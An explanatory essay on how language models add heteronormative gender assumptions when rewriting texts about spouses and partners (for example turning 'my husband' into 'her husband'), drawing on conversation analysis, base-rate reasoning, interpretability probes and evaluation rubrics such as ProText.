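# Heteronormative assumptions when language models rewrite texts about spouses and partners

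## Couples, gender cues and rewriting in English

When a language model rewrites or summarises a text about a couple, it sometimes wrongly assigns a gender that the original left open, often through a single pronoun. It tends to make the couple a man and a woman, so a narrator who mentions a husband becomes "she" and one who is marrying a woman becomes "he".

Suppose someone asks a model to turn this note into a third-person report: "My husband forgot the tickets, so I drove back for them." The word "husband" shows that one spouse is a man, but the writer appears only as "I", which has no gender in English. The report could grammatically use "her husband", "his husband" or "their husband", or avoid a pronoun for the writer, as in "The writer's husband forgot the tickets, which meant a drive back." Only "their" and the version without a pronoun keep to the information in the note. A model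 that writes "her husband" has added that the writer is a woman, which only the mention of a husband could have suggested.

Rewriting here covers any request for a new version of a text that should keep its facts. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle gender in such tasks, lists summaries, simplifications, expansions and changes of tone, audience or point of view, among others. These requests probably don't all carry the same risk. A more cheerful version of the ticket note can keep "I" and "my husband" without specifying the narrator's gender, whereas a summary or a news report normally moves the narrator into the third person, so the model has to choose a pronoun.

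In a blog post about the test, Kotek writes that people who ask for a change of tone probably expect the facts and the people, including their pronouns, to stay the same. Kotek concedes in a footnote that research on summarisation gives some reason to doubt the part about facts. The expectation is reasonable because the user has supplied the content and asked only for a different form. Anyone can also check a rewrite against its source, whereas in story writing the model invents the couple and has to decide who they are or leave that open.

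### Where English marks gender

A gender cue is anything in a text that indicates a person's gender. English has fewer of them than many languages, and they appear in only a few places.

| Kind of word | Indicates gender | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | he, she | I, you, we, singular "they" |
| Words for a partner | husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend | partner, spouse |
| Titles | Mr, Mrs, Ms, Miss | Dr |
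| First names | Sandra (by convention) | Leslie, Parker |

The cues differ in strength. "He" and "she" are explicit, but a name indicates gender only by convention and likelihood, since some women have names that most readers take for a man's. Kotek also separates nouns that mark gender in their form, such as "stewardess", from nouns like "nun" and "mother", which strongly imply a woman only through their meaning. English narrators can write for pages without revealing their gender, but in some other languages adjectives or verbs agree with the gender of the person. In French, a married woman writes that she is "mariée" and a married man that he is "marié", so the narrator's gender may be plain from the first sentence.

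"Husband" and "wife" describe a relationship between two people but give the gender of only one. "Alex's husband" is a man, but Alex may be of any gender. A reader who concludes that Alex is a woman has added the assumption that the two members of a couple have different genders. This assumption is easy to overlook because it holds for most couples. "Partner" and "spouse" give neither person's gender, so a reader who wants both has to find them elsewhere or make them up. These vaguer words are also not specific to one kind of couple. *Challenging heteronormativity (2016)*, a study of how gay and lesbian couples talk, notes that these couples use "partner", "boyfriend" and "girlfriend" for each other, words that listeners have customarily associated with a man and a woman.

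### Gendering, misgendering and the heteronormative assumption

Gendering means giving a person a gender in the output when the input gave none. If a model rewrites "the plumber came at nine" as "he came at nine", it has gendered the plumber.

Misgendering ordinarily means referring to a person by a gender that is not theirs. Kotek and colleagues define it by the person's gender identity and describe it as an act that undermines someone's sense of self. Comparing two texts cannot reveal anyone's identity, so in that setting misgendering means only changing a gender that the input gave, as when a model rewrites "Sam lost his keys" as "Sam lost her keys".

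To make a heteronormative assumption is to treat a couple as a man and a woman when the text gives no reason to, or gives reason to think otherwise. The standard example is a rewrite that changes "my husband" to "her husband". The adjective comes from "heteronormativity", which Kitzinger (2005), in *Heteronormativity in action*, explains as the everyday production of heterosexuality as normal, natural and taken for granted. Psychologists often use the term "cultural heterosexism" instead. Thorne, Hegarty and Hepper (2021), in *Love is heterosexual-by-default*, treat the two terms as largely overlapping in meaning, with separate histories in queer theory and psychology.

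Gendering and misgendering describe a change from input to output. A heteronormative assumption is one possible reason for that change, as are stereotypes about jobs or hobbies. If a man wrote the ticket note, the report misgenders him, but anyone who has only the two texts will record "her husband" as gendering because the note doesn't give the writer's gender. If a woman wrote it, the report is correct by chance, but this is still gendering because the model couldn't have known her gender.

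### The same inference in conversation

People draw this inference too, and sociologists have recordings of them doing it, which they study turn by turn using a method called conversation analysis. Kitzinger (2005), in *Speaking as a heterosexual*, re-examined the field's founding recordings to trace how speakers present themselves and each other as heterosexual. They did it in passing, by mentioning a husband, a wife or an in-law, or by identifying somebody as another person's spouse. In 59 after-hours calls to a doctor, Kitzinger found that the family terms callers used together described a standard household of a married man and woman living with their own dependent children.

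Kitzinger and Wilkinson (2017), in *Referring to persons*, later cautioned that speakers who use gendered words such as "husband" are not always trying to make gender relevant. The writer of the ticket note is explaining a drive, and a reader who infers the writer's gender from it is going beyond what the writer said.

As Wilkinson and Kitzinger (2008) point out in *Using Conversation Analysis in Feminist and Critical Research*, the classic recordings overwhelmingly capture the talk of heterosexuals, so they reveal little about what happens when the inference is wrong. *Speaking as a Lesbian* (Land and Kitzinger, 2005) draws instead on 150 telephone calls that five lesbian households in England recorded. With friends and relatives who already knew they were lesbians, the women mentioned their partners as casually as anyone else does. With strangers at insurers, surgeries and helplines, they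 tended to say "partner" or "spouse", and the stranger sometimes answered with "husband" or "he".

Sometimes the caller did not correct the assumption that her spouse was a man. A woman whom Land and Kitzinger call Janice rang a car insurer and asked for cover for "self and spouse". The salesman said he had two legally binding questions that applied to her and her husband, and asked whether that was okay. She said it was. Land and Kitzinger attribute her answer more to the structure of the call than to shyness, since a correction would have interrupted a longer piece of business and the spouse's gender made no difference to the questions. Minutes later, after Janice had audibly consulted a woman in the house about an old claim, the salesman went back to "spouse". Janice referred to her spouse as "her" only after that.

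The recordings contain only one open correction. Janice told a second insurer, "It's not my husband it's my wife", and the salesman apologised. His computer would not accept two women as a married couple, and the call ran for another 28 minutes while he consulted a manager. Such difficulties are probably why callers more often corrected the error in passing. When a health helpline adviser asked whether Nicola's partner was in pain, and used "he", Nicola answered with "she". The adviser later said "her", and neither remarked on the change.

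The call most relevant to rewriting went less smoothly. Nicola was registering her partner with a dentist. When the receptionist asked for "his name", Nicola said Sandra Ferry. The receptionist checked the surname, asked for the first name again, heard "Sandra" a second time, and then asked whether the registration was "for him or for you". She had heard a clear gender cue twice but still tried to keep her assumption that the partner was a man. Only when Nicola replied "It's for her" did the receptionist understand and apologise. An assumption about couples can therefore fill in missing information and also persist for a while despite information that contradicts it.

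The recordings are good evidence of how the inference works and of the burden it puts on the person who has to deal with it, but they cannot show how often strangers make it. They come from five volunteer households, and the volunteers chose which calls to record and could delete any they liked. The law has also changed. Same-sex couples could not marry in the United Kingdom in 2005 (Janice and her wife had married in Canada), so a salesman who turned "spouse" into "husband" had a legal basis for doing so that he would not have now.

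On the telephone, people judge a caller's gender by voice and trust that judgement. Land and Kitzinger found no call in which a listener, on learning that a woman's partner was female, began to doubt that the caller was a woman. Listeners instead make an assumption about the partner, and a woman's "spouse" becomes her "husband". In a written note such as "my husband forgot the tickets", the reader knows the partner's gender but has no voice from which to judge the narrator's, so the same assumption that couples are heterosexual makes the narrator "she". A caller can correct the mistake in the next sentence, but a rewritten text may go straight to a third party, and the person it describes may never see it.

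When people make this inference, they seem to rely on more than the fact that most couples are a man and a woman. *The straight categorization bias* (Alt, Lick and Johnson, 2020) reports that people who judge others' sexual orientation label them straight more often than gay, and that the small share of gay people in the population does not fully explain this. The paper attributes the bias partly to motive, because people think a mistaken "gay" label could put someone in harm's way and weigh the evidence accordingly. That explanation concerns judgements of individuals and gives no reason to think a language model has the same motive. In any case, the frequency of male-female couples would justify a guess only where someone has to make one. A salesman filling in a form may have to, but the author of a third-person report can write "the writer's husband" without guessing the writer's gender.

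Experiments on what people have in mind when no type of couple is specified provide similar but weaker evidence. Thorne and colleagues asked 207 heterosexual participants to list features of romantic love, either without specifying a type of couple or with instructions to think of heterosexual, lesbian or gay male couples. The unspecified lists resembled the heterosexual lists more closely than the lesbian or gay ones. However, all the lists had much in common, and when the researchers later asked heterosexual participants to rate ready-made features instead of listing their own, the ratings were similar for every type of couple. The default seems to reflect what comes to mind unprompted more than a settled belief that the couples love differently.

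### Why older tests of gender bias missed couples

Researchers measured gender bias in language software for years before anyone tested rewriting in this way. Much of that work used pronoun resolution, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. Kotek gives a typical sentence: "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with patients." In context, "she" refers to the physician, but a system that relies on stereotypes may choose the secretary. Testers measure this bias by comparing the system's accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype with its accuracy on sentences that go against it. WinoBias and WinoGender, the best-known tests of this type, consist of short template sentences that vary details such as the occupation and the pronoun.

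The design addresses a real question, and Kotek notes that the task is still difficult for models. However, it does not cover the ticket note. The people in the example are an employer and an employee, and the stereotype being tested is about a job. An assumption about couples is about a relationship, and it can arise when neither person has any stereotyped feature. The test sentence also already contains the pronoun, so the system has to interpret a gender cue and has no opportunity to invent one. The tests often cover only "he" and "she", which leaves out singular "they" and texts with no pronoun.

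Other established tests come closer to what current models do. Kotek and colleagues describe one group that supplies an opening phrase and scores the continuation, and another that offers a fixed set of answers and records which one the model prefers. But neither group tests whether a model keeps the people in a complete text the same when rewriting it. A model could resolve every pronoun in WinoBias correctly and still change "my husband" to "her husband" when rewriting a text, and its WinoBias score would not show the error.

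## How a model infers the gender of a partner or narrator

Four steps lead from "my husband" in a note to "her husband" in a report of it.

1. The new version needs a gendered word at a point where the source had none.
2. The model draws on the cues in the source, such as names, jobs, hobbies and household tasks.
3. One of those cues is the gender of the other partner, which the model treats as evidence that this person has the opposite gender.
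4. The model writes the likeliest word.

Anyone who compares the two texts can see the first and last steps. The middle two are a reconstruction that fits the outputs, but a simpler process might fit some of them too. Perhaps the model writes "her husband" only because those words occur together far more often than "his husband" in its training text, without ever assigning the narrator a gender.

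In the fourth step, the software around the language model chooses the next word using the probabilities the model has given to every possible word. It either takes the most probable word or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "her" has a probability of 0.9 and "his" has 0.1, taking the most probable word produces "her" every time, so a pattern that holds for most couples in the training text holds for all couples in the output.

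### Why the third person forces a choice

A third-person version has to replace every "I", "me" and "my", and the usual replacements are forms of "he" and "she".

Early research on this kind of conversion treated the choice of pronoun as a matter of grammar. *Converting the Point of View of Messages Spoken to Virtual Assistants* (2020) describes a voice assistant that relays messages, so that Jill hears "Joe asks if you are coming for dinner". The model's tasks include changing "I" to "he" and "am" to "is" to match. *He Said, She Said* (2022) turns chat dialogue into third-person statements through four operations: working out who each pronoun refers to, changing the syntax, making the language formal and attributing emotions. In its example, Laura's message that she needs a new printer becomes a sentence about Laura with "she" in it. Choosing a gender is not one of the four, although the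 example depends on it. This rarely causes trouble when the speaker is called Laura, but the ticket note doesn't give its writer's name.

A model can avoid choosing the narrator's gender by using "the writer" or "they", but it has to do so at every mention. Words for a partner make this harder because they nearly always come with a possessive. A report can mention "the tickets" without saying whose they are, but "the husband" sounds odd without saying whose husband he is.

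So far, the model has inferred the narrator's gender from the partner's. It can also infer the partner's gender from that of a known person, as Land and Kitzinger's insurance salesman did in turning "spouse" into "husband". Rewriting requires this second kind of inference less often, because "spouse" can remain "spouse" in the third person, and the model needs a gendered word only if it later uses a pronoun for the spouse. The first kind is therefore probably more common in rewriting, though nobody seems to have counted.

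Kotek and colleagues print a humorous rewrite that changes "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband". The model did not have to assume that Regina would marry a man, because the source later calls the spouse "him".

People make this inference when they write. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), an experiment on predictive text, participants continued a wedding story whose opening specified one partner's gender. They specified the other partner's gender in about 89% of stories, and without suggestions from the software they defaulted to a man and a woman. Inventing a character is a different task from rewriting, but models learn from text of this kind.

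### Eli, Emma and Kelsey

Kotek and colleagues give three examples of rewrites that present a couple as a man and a woman when the original text did not. The team collected these outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in April 2025, so they don't show how often current models make this error.

In the first source text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband" and sets the table, and the husband comes home from work. The text uses no pronoun for Eli, and the name is conventionally a man's. In GPT-4o's journalistic version, Eli sets the table "just as her husband arrived home". The added "her" makes Eli a woman. The source was already in the third person, so the model did not need to add a pronoun to change the point of view. The more likely trigger is the phrase "the husband", which reads strangely in a news report, and the model replaced it with a possessive.

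The model used "her" even though the name suggested otherwise. The word "husband" could have led to this through the assumption that a husband has a wife. The scene could have too, since cooking for a spouse who is out at work is stereotypically a woman's role. One example is not enough to separate the effects of these two cues.

The second narrator tells a "buddy" that Emma has broken up with them. Emma is conventionally a woman's name, but the text leaves the narrator's gender open. Gemini's journalistic version added "his", saying the separation was "reportedly initiated by his partner, Emma". Emma's name is the obvious cue, but "buddy" may have suggested two men talking. The model may also have used "his" without any cue, because Kotek and colleagues found that both models leaned towards masculine pronouns when a noun left the gender open. A few words later, the same sentence calls the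 narrator "the individual", a neutral noun the model could have used earlier.

The third narrator is about to marry Kelsey and looks forward to calling her "my wife". Both "her" and "wife" show that Kelsey is a woman, but nothing shows the narrator's gender. In Gemini's humorous version, which stays in the first person, the narrator announces that Kelsey has agreed to "make an honest man out of me". The joke required a gender here, although the grammar didn't. The traditional idiom is to "make an honest woman" of somebody, so the model changed the stock wording to fit a groom. A request that keeps the "I" is less likely to add a gender than one that removes it, but the risk evidently remains.

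The assumption that a couple is a man and a woman explains all three outputs, while two other explanations do not. Kotek and colleagues have noticed that models may mix up people's genders when a text mentions several people, but that would have produced the opposite errors. A model that gave Eli the husband's gender would have written "his husband", and one that gave the narrator Emma's or Kelsey's gender would have made the narrator a woman. A general leaning towards masculine words explains "his partner" and "an honest man" but not "her husband". This is a reason to prefer the first explanation, but it falls well short of proving it, because there are only three examples and the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem.

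The same models sometimes left the narrator's gender unspecified when the cues were almost identical. GPT-4o described a narrator who gets to call Joselyn "my wife" as a "local resident" announcing "their engagement". Gemini turned a narrator buying a gift for "my husband" into a customer with "their husband". The partner's gender therefore seems to influence, but not determine, the gender a model infers for the narrator.

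Models can also assign a gender to a narrator when no partner is involved. After a narrator described being caught hunting on national park land, GPT-4o wrote about a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. When a text mentions both a partner and a hobby, the model may therefore have inferred the narrator's gender from the hobby rather than the partner.

### How far the odds go

A guess about the narrator's gender could still be good if the odds are strong enough, and some old Twitter data give an idea of those odds. In *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011) studied which everyday actions men and women mention. Twitter did not disclose users' gender, so they guessed it by matching first names against lists of popular American names for men and women, and dropped users whose names were on neither list. To check these guesses, they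 counted who wrote certain phrases about partners, in a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

| Phrase | Users classed as women | Users classed as men |
|---|---|---|
| my husband | 93% | 7% |
| my boyfriend | 90% | 10% |
| my wife | 13% | 87% |
| my girlfriend | 27% | 73% |

On these figures, someone who always picks the narrator's more likely gender is right about 93% of the time for "my husband" and 87% of the time for "my wife". All the errors fall on people with same-sex spouses, because this method calls every man who mentions a husband "she" and every woman who mentions a wife "he".

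Choosing the pronoun at random in proportion to the odds barely helps. A model that wrote "she" 93% of the time and "he" 7% of the time would be right in about 87% of cases (0.93² + 0.07²), which is worse than the 93% it would get by always writing "she". It would still use the wrong pronoun for 93% of the men.

The figures are rough. Herdağdelen and Baroni meant them as a sanity check and warn that guessing gender from names is noisy, because users invent names and some names are unisex. Some of the 7% are probably women with a name from the men's list, or men quoting somebody else. Some of the 27% for "my girlfriend" may be women writing about a friend. The tweets date from the winter of 2009–10, when few countries allowed same-sex couples to marry. The method also classifies everyone as a man or a woman. Finally, the percentages depend on the sample being balanced. On a forum with four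 men to every woman, the same rates of use would mean that the writer of "my husband" is a woman only 77% of the time.

A name changes the odds much more. Suppose that 98% of people with the writer's first name are men. This is an illustrative figure and not a measurement for "Eli". If the two cues are independent, the odds multiply. "My husband" gives odds of 93 to 7 that the writer is a woman, and the name gives odds of 2 to 98:

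(93 ÷ 7) × (2 ÷ 98) = 186 ÷ 686

That makes 186 chances of a woman against 686 of a man, so the probability that the writer is a woman is 186 ÷ 872, or about 21%. The better guess is now that the writer is a man with a husband.

Independence here means that women with a typical man's name mention husbands as often as other women do, and likewise for men. This is plausible, but the Twitter data cannot confirm it, because the men in it were identified from name lists. The result is also sensitive to the 7% figure. If 2 in 100 people who mention a husband are men, the two cues cancel out and the probability is exactly 50%. If 1 in 100 is a man, the probability that the writer is a woman rises to about 67%, and "her husband" is still wrong about one time in three.

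Eli's text differs a little from this example because it is about Eli, doesn't contain "my husband", and mentions cooking. Nobody has measured how much the cooking should count. But base rates for husbands do not by themselves justify writing "her husband" for somebody called Eli. A model that writes it anyway is giving too little weight to the name, or too much to the husband or the cooking.

### The case for guessing, and the reply

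A reasonable defence of guessing from base rates is that people could hardly understand each other without it. In *When a Man Says He Is Pregnant*, Wu and Cai (2024) recorded the brain activity of Mandarin speakers as they listened to sentences that did or did not fit the speaker's voice. When a man mentioned getting a manicure, listeners showed a response that researchers associate with extra effort in fitting a word to its context. When he mentioned being pregnant, they showed a different response, associated with detecting and correcting an error. Wu and Cai conclude that listeners combine what they hear with what they expect of the speaker, and that this is a rational way to reach the most probable interpretation.

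On this view, a model that infers that the writer of "my husband" is a woman is interpreting the text well. Such inferences can also help the user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of somebody who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. A model that has inferred that the user is French gives the rate for the euro.

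But unlike a listener's private expectation, a model's guess appears in the rewrite, and a reader who never sees the source cannot tell that "her" was a guess. The defence also compares a guess that is right 93% of the time only with a coin toss, and leaves out neutral wording such as "their husband". Where such wording is available, a correct guess helps the reader very little. On the Twitter odds, the guess is wrong about once in 14 times, so guessing makes sense only if a wrong gender is less than about 14 times as bad as a slightly awkward phrase.

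Given this, I don't think the defence works for ordinary English rewriting. It still partly works for translation into languages whose grammar requires a gender.

Wu and Cai's second result also suggests that listeners may mentally correct what they hear when they think it is impossible. The dentist's receptionist who twice heard "Sandra" and still asked about "him" seems to have done this. A rewrite that calls Eli Thompson "she", as if Eli were a wife, looks similar, but any claim that the model makes such a correction internally would be a guess.

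### What researchers have found inside models

Outputs alone cannot show which cue a model used, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes from a text at each layer. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property such as the user's gender from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, researchers apply a technique called steering, in which they shift the activations in the direction the probe identified and check whether the output changes.

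Researchers understand fairly well how a model gets from a gendered word to a pronoun, at least in small models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) traced this process in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, for sentences in which a name calls for "he" or "she". The first layer processes the name, components in the middle layers attend to it from later in the sentence, and components near the end of the model produce the pronoun.

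*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly analyzed "The princess lost her crown". The model gave "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost", and the researchers reduced the computation behind this prediction to 150 small parts. Keeping only those parts raised the probability to nearly 1. But it fell to 0.443 when the researchers disturbed the remaining parts in the most damaging way they could find, so the 150 parts don't fully explain the prediction.

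*Beyond Components* (2025) also provides causal evidence. It replaced a model's activations along gender-related directions with averages from sentences of the opposite gender, and amplified them. In sentences that called for "he", the gap between the scores for "he" and "she" went from about 2.5 in favour of "he" to about 42 in favour of "she". This shows that the pronoun can depend on these directions, but the intervention pushed the model far outside its normal range, so the size of the change is weak evidence about ordinary use.

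In all of this work, the cue and the pronoun belong to the same person, as when a princess loses her crown. *GKnow* (2026), another study of how models process gender, separates factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("woman" and "she"), from stereotypical gender, which is a social association ("nurse" and "she"). The inference about couples fits neither category neatly, because "husband" is factually male but "she" refers to his spouse. Researchers have measured how a model gets from a person's name to that person's pronoun. A model may get from a husband to his spouse's pronoun by a similar route, with the gender reversed, but this is conjecture.

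Research on how chatbots represent their users is relevant here because the narrator of a pasted text is often the user. The blog post *What gives you away* builds on 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who designed a dashboard to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. They used probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the chatbot's activations, and found that altering those activations changed its answers.

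*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) extended this to four newer open models. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained probes on 2,500 invented conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, then tested them on users who gave only indirect cues. For Magistral, a French model, the probe separated typical men's and women's first names almost perfectly. The gender the probes inferred from users' jobs tracked the real share of women in those jobs, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. In the fourth, OLMo, whose training data are public, the inferred gender also tracked how often the training text showed women in each job. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say they have not shown that the training data caused this pattern.

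Two of their checks are relevant to couples. The probes still worked when users implied their gender with phrases such as "as a husband" or "as a wife", although these phrases describe the user, whereas "my husband" describes someone else. The probes also distinguished users from the people they mentioned, as in a message from a pregnant user about a man who gave up his seat on a bus bench. This suggests that the larger models do not simply assign one person's gender to everyone in the text, but it does not show what they infer when the partner's gender is the only cue.

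The researchers also steered the activations along the gender direction, which changed the models' guesses about whether the user's name was Luna or Max. But models do not use everything a probe can find. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested messages that ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could recover the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy (chance is 50%), but the name had no effect on the answers. Detecting "female narrator" with a probe after "my husband" would therefore not be enough to explain "her husband" in the output.

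The only direct test of partner cues that I would give any weight is a small one in *What gives you away*, and its result goes against a heteronormative assumption. The test used a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with probes like those Chen and colleagues had trained. The reading for a male user was 0.94 on a neutral question, 0.95 with "My wife and I" and 0.97 with "My husband and I". If the model assumed that a user with a husband is a woman, the last phrase should have lowered the reading. In the comments, the author reports that "I have a husband" did read as female, but also that mentioning a brother or sister tends to make the user read as that sibling's gender.

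This looks like the confusion between people that Kotek and colleagues described, and it is the opposite of what happened to Eli, Emma and Kelsey. The author doubts that it would recur in larger models. The probe may also be part of the cause. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained theirs on messages that mention other people with different attributes, and a probe without such training might react to any gendered word. A commenter asked whether the strong male reading came from the probe rather than the model, so the author ran further tests. When asked directly after one neutral message, the model said the user was male 78% of the time, while the probe leaned male 85% of the time. The model therefore probably has a male default, which the probe exaggerates.

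Defaults also depend on the request. Choi and colleagues found that when they asked Llama-3.1 models to "Write a story about me in 3rd person", the main character was almost always female. They had hoped to use such requests to reveal what the model had inferred about the user, but had to discard this one because its wording determined the gender. A story about the user is close to a third-person rewrite, and here a model from the same family as the one with the male default favored female characters. A "her" in a rewrite could therefore come from the kind of text the user requested rather than from the mention of a husband.

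Choi and colleagues also distinguish a user's actual attributes from those the model's behaviour implies. In real conversations, their method for reading the model's activations matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender implied by the model's later answers 73% of the time. The second figure matters more for a rewrite, because the pronoun depends on what the model has inferred, even when that inference is wrong.

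These methods could settle the question about couples. A researcher could take the ticket note, change only "husband" to "wife" or "spouse", and read the model's inference about the narrator's gender from its activations before the rewrite begins. Steering those activations to change the inference would then show whether the pronoun in the report changes with it. If it does not, the model may write "her husband" more because the phrase is familiar than because it has inferred that the narrator is a woman, and instructions not to assume the narrator's gender would target the wrong step.

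## How evaluations classify the error

Evaluators have to decide what kind of error a rewrite such as "her husband" is before they can count it. Two research teams have published rules for this. The rules agree on simple cases, but neither team designed them around couples, and they have some gaps when applied to texts about couples.

### The ProText policy and the Microsoft scores

Kotek and colleagues count two kinds of error in ProText. Gendering is adding a gendered pronoun that the input lacks, and misgendering is changing a gendered noun or pronoun so that it refers to a different gender. A rewrite may use pronouns that match the gender cues in the input, neutral pronouns, or no pronouns. The error rate is the share of rewrites with either error.

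A footnote qualifies the permission to use neutral pronouns. Someone who has explicitly asked for "he" or "she" may regard "they" as misgendering, and Kotek and colleagues propose amending the policy for texts in which people state such a preference. ProText contains no such texts.

The policy is ambiguous about "husband" and "wife". Suppose a model turns "My husband is tired and wants to go home" into "The writer's husband is tired, and he wants to go home". The word "he" is acceptable because it matches a cue in the input, but it is also an error because it is a gendered pronoun that the input lacks. Kotek and colleagues scored the rewrites with an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's outputs) and reviewed its labels by hand. The judge's instructions favour the strict reading, under which a rewrite should have no pronoun for a husband if the source had none. The lenient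 reading makes more sense, because "he" tells the reader nothing new after "husband".

Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, gave each meeting summary two yes-or-no scores. A summary contains a Gender Mistake if it refers to someone by a different gender from the one specified in the transcript, such as "he" for a woman or a non-binary person. It contains a Gender Assumption if it gives someone a gender when the transcript doesn't specify one.

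The researchers invented the meetings, so they knew which genders each transcript should reveal. In one scenario, a man, a woman and a person whose gender is not readily identifiable discuss the launch of a soap brand. A summary makes a mistake if it calls the woman "he" and an assumption if it calls the person of unclear gender "she", and it can do both. The request encouraged assumptions because it required the model to name all the participants and specify their genders first. The two ProText requests were only for a journalistic or a humorous version.

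| Input | Rewrite | ProText policy | Microsoft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender cue | he | Gendering | Gender Assumption |
| she | he | Misgendering | Gender Mistake |
| they | he | Gendering | Mistake if the person is non-binary, Assumption if the gender is unknown |
| salesperson | salesman | Not covered by the wording | Gender Assumption |
| he | they | Allowed | Unclear |

The row for "they" is ambiguous because the word has two uses. It can refer to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know, or to someone who goes by "they". Kotek and colleagues list changes from "they" to "he" or "she" as gendering, yet they described it as misgendering when a model made this change for a Mrs. Thompson.

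In the last row, a model replaces a gendered pronoun with a neutral one. Sitaram and colleagues say in their introduction that neutral language can misgender a person whose preferred pronouns are known. But their judge checks for a summary that refers to "a different gender", and it is unclear from the instructions whether "they" counts.

Language models also have trouble telling mistakes from assumptions. With early versions of the Microsoft prompt for mistakes, the judge (GPT-4o) also counted assumptions, so the researchers repeated several times that it must not. Its agreement with human raters remained poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 for assumptions and 0.14 for mistakes (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Human raters' agreement with each other was 0.82 for assumptions. The judge also compared summaries side by side, but the printed prompt for comparing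 mistakes is worded to compare assumptions. Any result that relies on an LLM judge to tell the two errors apart therefore needs a human check.

### Couples among the "additional" errors

ProText scores one person in each text, the main person. The judge ignores pronouns for anybody else, and it ignores nouns such as "husband" and "man" altogether. Most errors about couples therefore fall outside the main error rates. Kotek and colleagues report them with other errors they noticed, which together amount to 2.2% of the data, under five headings:

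- **Misgendering "enforced by assumptions of heteronormativity".** The examples are the rewrites about Eli, Emma and Kelsey.
- **Gendering of authors.** A narrator who mentions a barber becomes a client who had "his hair and beard" trimmed.
- **Pluralised "they".** A source says of a neighbour, Mr. Jackson, "They seem fine", and the rewrite describes "the Jacksons".
- **Gendered neutral nouns.** A "salesperson" becomes a "salesman".
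- **Neutralised gendered inputs.** A hairdresser whom the source calls "he" becomes "they". Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job or the job had no strong stereotype. They do not count it as misgendering, though they accept that some people would.

The heading about heteronormativity gives a reason for the error, whereas the other headings describe a change in the text. One rewrite can therefore belong under two headings, and Kotek and colleagues mention the Kelsey rewrite again under gendering of authors.

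The word "misgendering" in that heading does not fit their own policy. A model misgenders someone only if it changes a gendered noun or pronoun that the input used for that person. Emma's former partner and the narrator who is marrying Kelsey appear in the printed sources only as "I", "me" and "my", and Eli has a name but no pronoun. All three cases are therefore gendering, because the model supplied a gender that the source had not stated. On the Microsoft scores, all three would count as assumptions.

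Eli is the most debatable of the three cases, because the name suggests a man and the rewrite says "her". However, the model kept the name, and the policy's examples of cues are pronouns and grammatical agreement. Sitaram and colleagues go further and list guesses from traditionally gendered names among the causes of misgendering. If a name is too weak to justify "he", it is also too weak to make "her" contradict the source, so "her" counts as a guess, though a poor one.

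The literal rule against gendering does not cover nouns. The phrase "an honest man" in the Kelsey rewrite contains no pronoun for the narrator, so the rule does not apply, but the phrase is still gendering in the broader sense that Kotek and colleagues define earlier in the paper.

Scoring such nouns is feasible. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) had two experts read 2,400 passages by language models and note any unnecessary gendered words, such as "girl" or "man". The experts agreed 98% of the time on a sample of 200 passages that both read. Automatic scoring by pronoun missed these words. For example, one prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his", but some models still called Elizabeth a girl. Subramonian and colleagues add that whether such a word misgenders a real person depends on context.

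Translation offers a clearer example of a system changing the gender of someone in a couple. In the Spanish sentence "la abogada besó a su esposa" ("the lawyer kissed her wife"), the feminine "abogada" shows that the lawyer is a woman. *Whose wife is it anyway?* (Stewart and Mihalcea, 2024) shows Google Translate producing "his wife" for a sentence of this kind. Because the source stated the lawyer's gender and the translation changed it, this is misgendering even on a strict comparison of the two texts. Stewart and Mihalcea test only grammatical gender, because a woman may also go by the masculine "el abogado".

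The table below sorts errors by the person affected and by what the input stated. The examples are invented.

| Person affected | Input leaves the gender open: gendering | Input states the gender: misgendering |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator | "My husband cooked" becomes "her husband cooked" | "I'm a dad and my husband cooked" becomes "her husband cooked" |
| Main person (Leslie) | "Leslie has a wife" becomes "Leslie and his wife" | "Leslie loves her wife" becomes "Leslie loves his wife" |
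| Partner | "Leslie's spouse called" becomes "Leslie's husband called" | "Leslie's wife called" becomes "Leslie's husband called" |

All three rewrites that Kotek and colleagues print belong in the middle column. Two concern narrators, and the other concerns Eli, who counts as a partner because the main person in that text is apparently "the husband".

This also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Kotek and colleagues write that errors almost disappeared when the input contained gendered pronouns, and that the remaining ones "happened only to enforce assumptions of heteronormativity". They may have seen such cases, but none of the printed examples is one, because the source never uses a gendered pronoun for the person whose gender the model supplied.

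### Why the label matters when the true genders are unknown

An evaluator who has only the original text and the rewrite can prove that a model added a gender, but not that the gender is wrong. Suppose a model writes "her husband" for 100 narrators who mention a husband. On the Twitter odds, about 93 of them are women. The evaluator can correctly report 100 cases of gendering, because the model added a gender each time. Reporting 100 cases of misgendering, in the ordinary sense of the word, would be wrong for about 93 of them, and the evaluator can't identify the other seven or so from the texts.

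Researchers who study summaries call added information an "extrinsic" hallucination if the source does not support it, even when it is true. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of research papers, found content that the source did not contain in 22 of 120 generated summaries, and the added information was usually correct. Specifying a spouse's or partner's gender when the source does not is the same kind of error.

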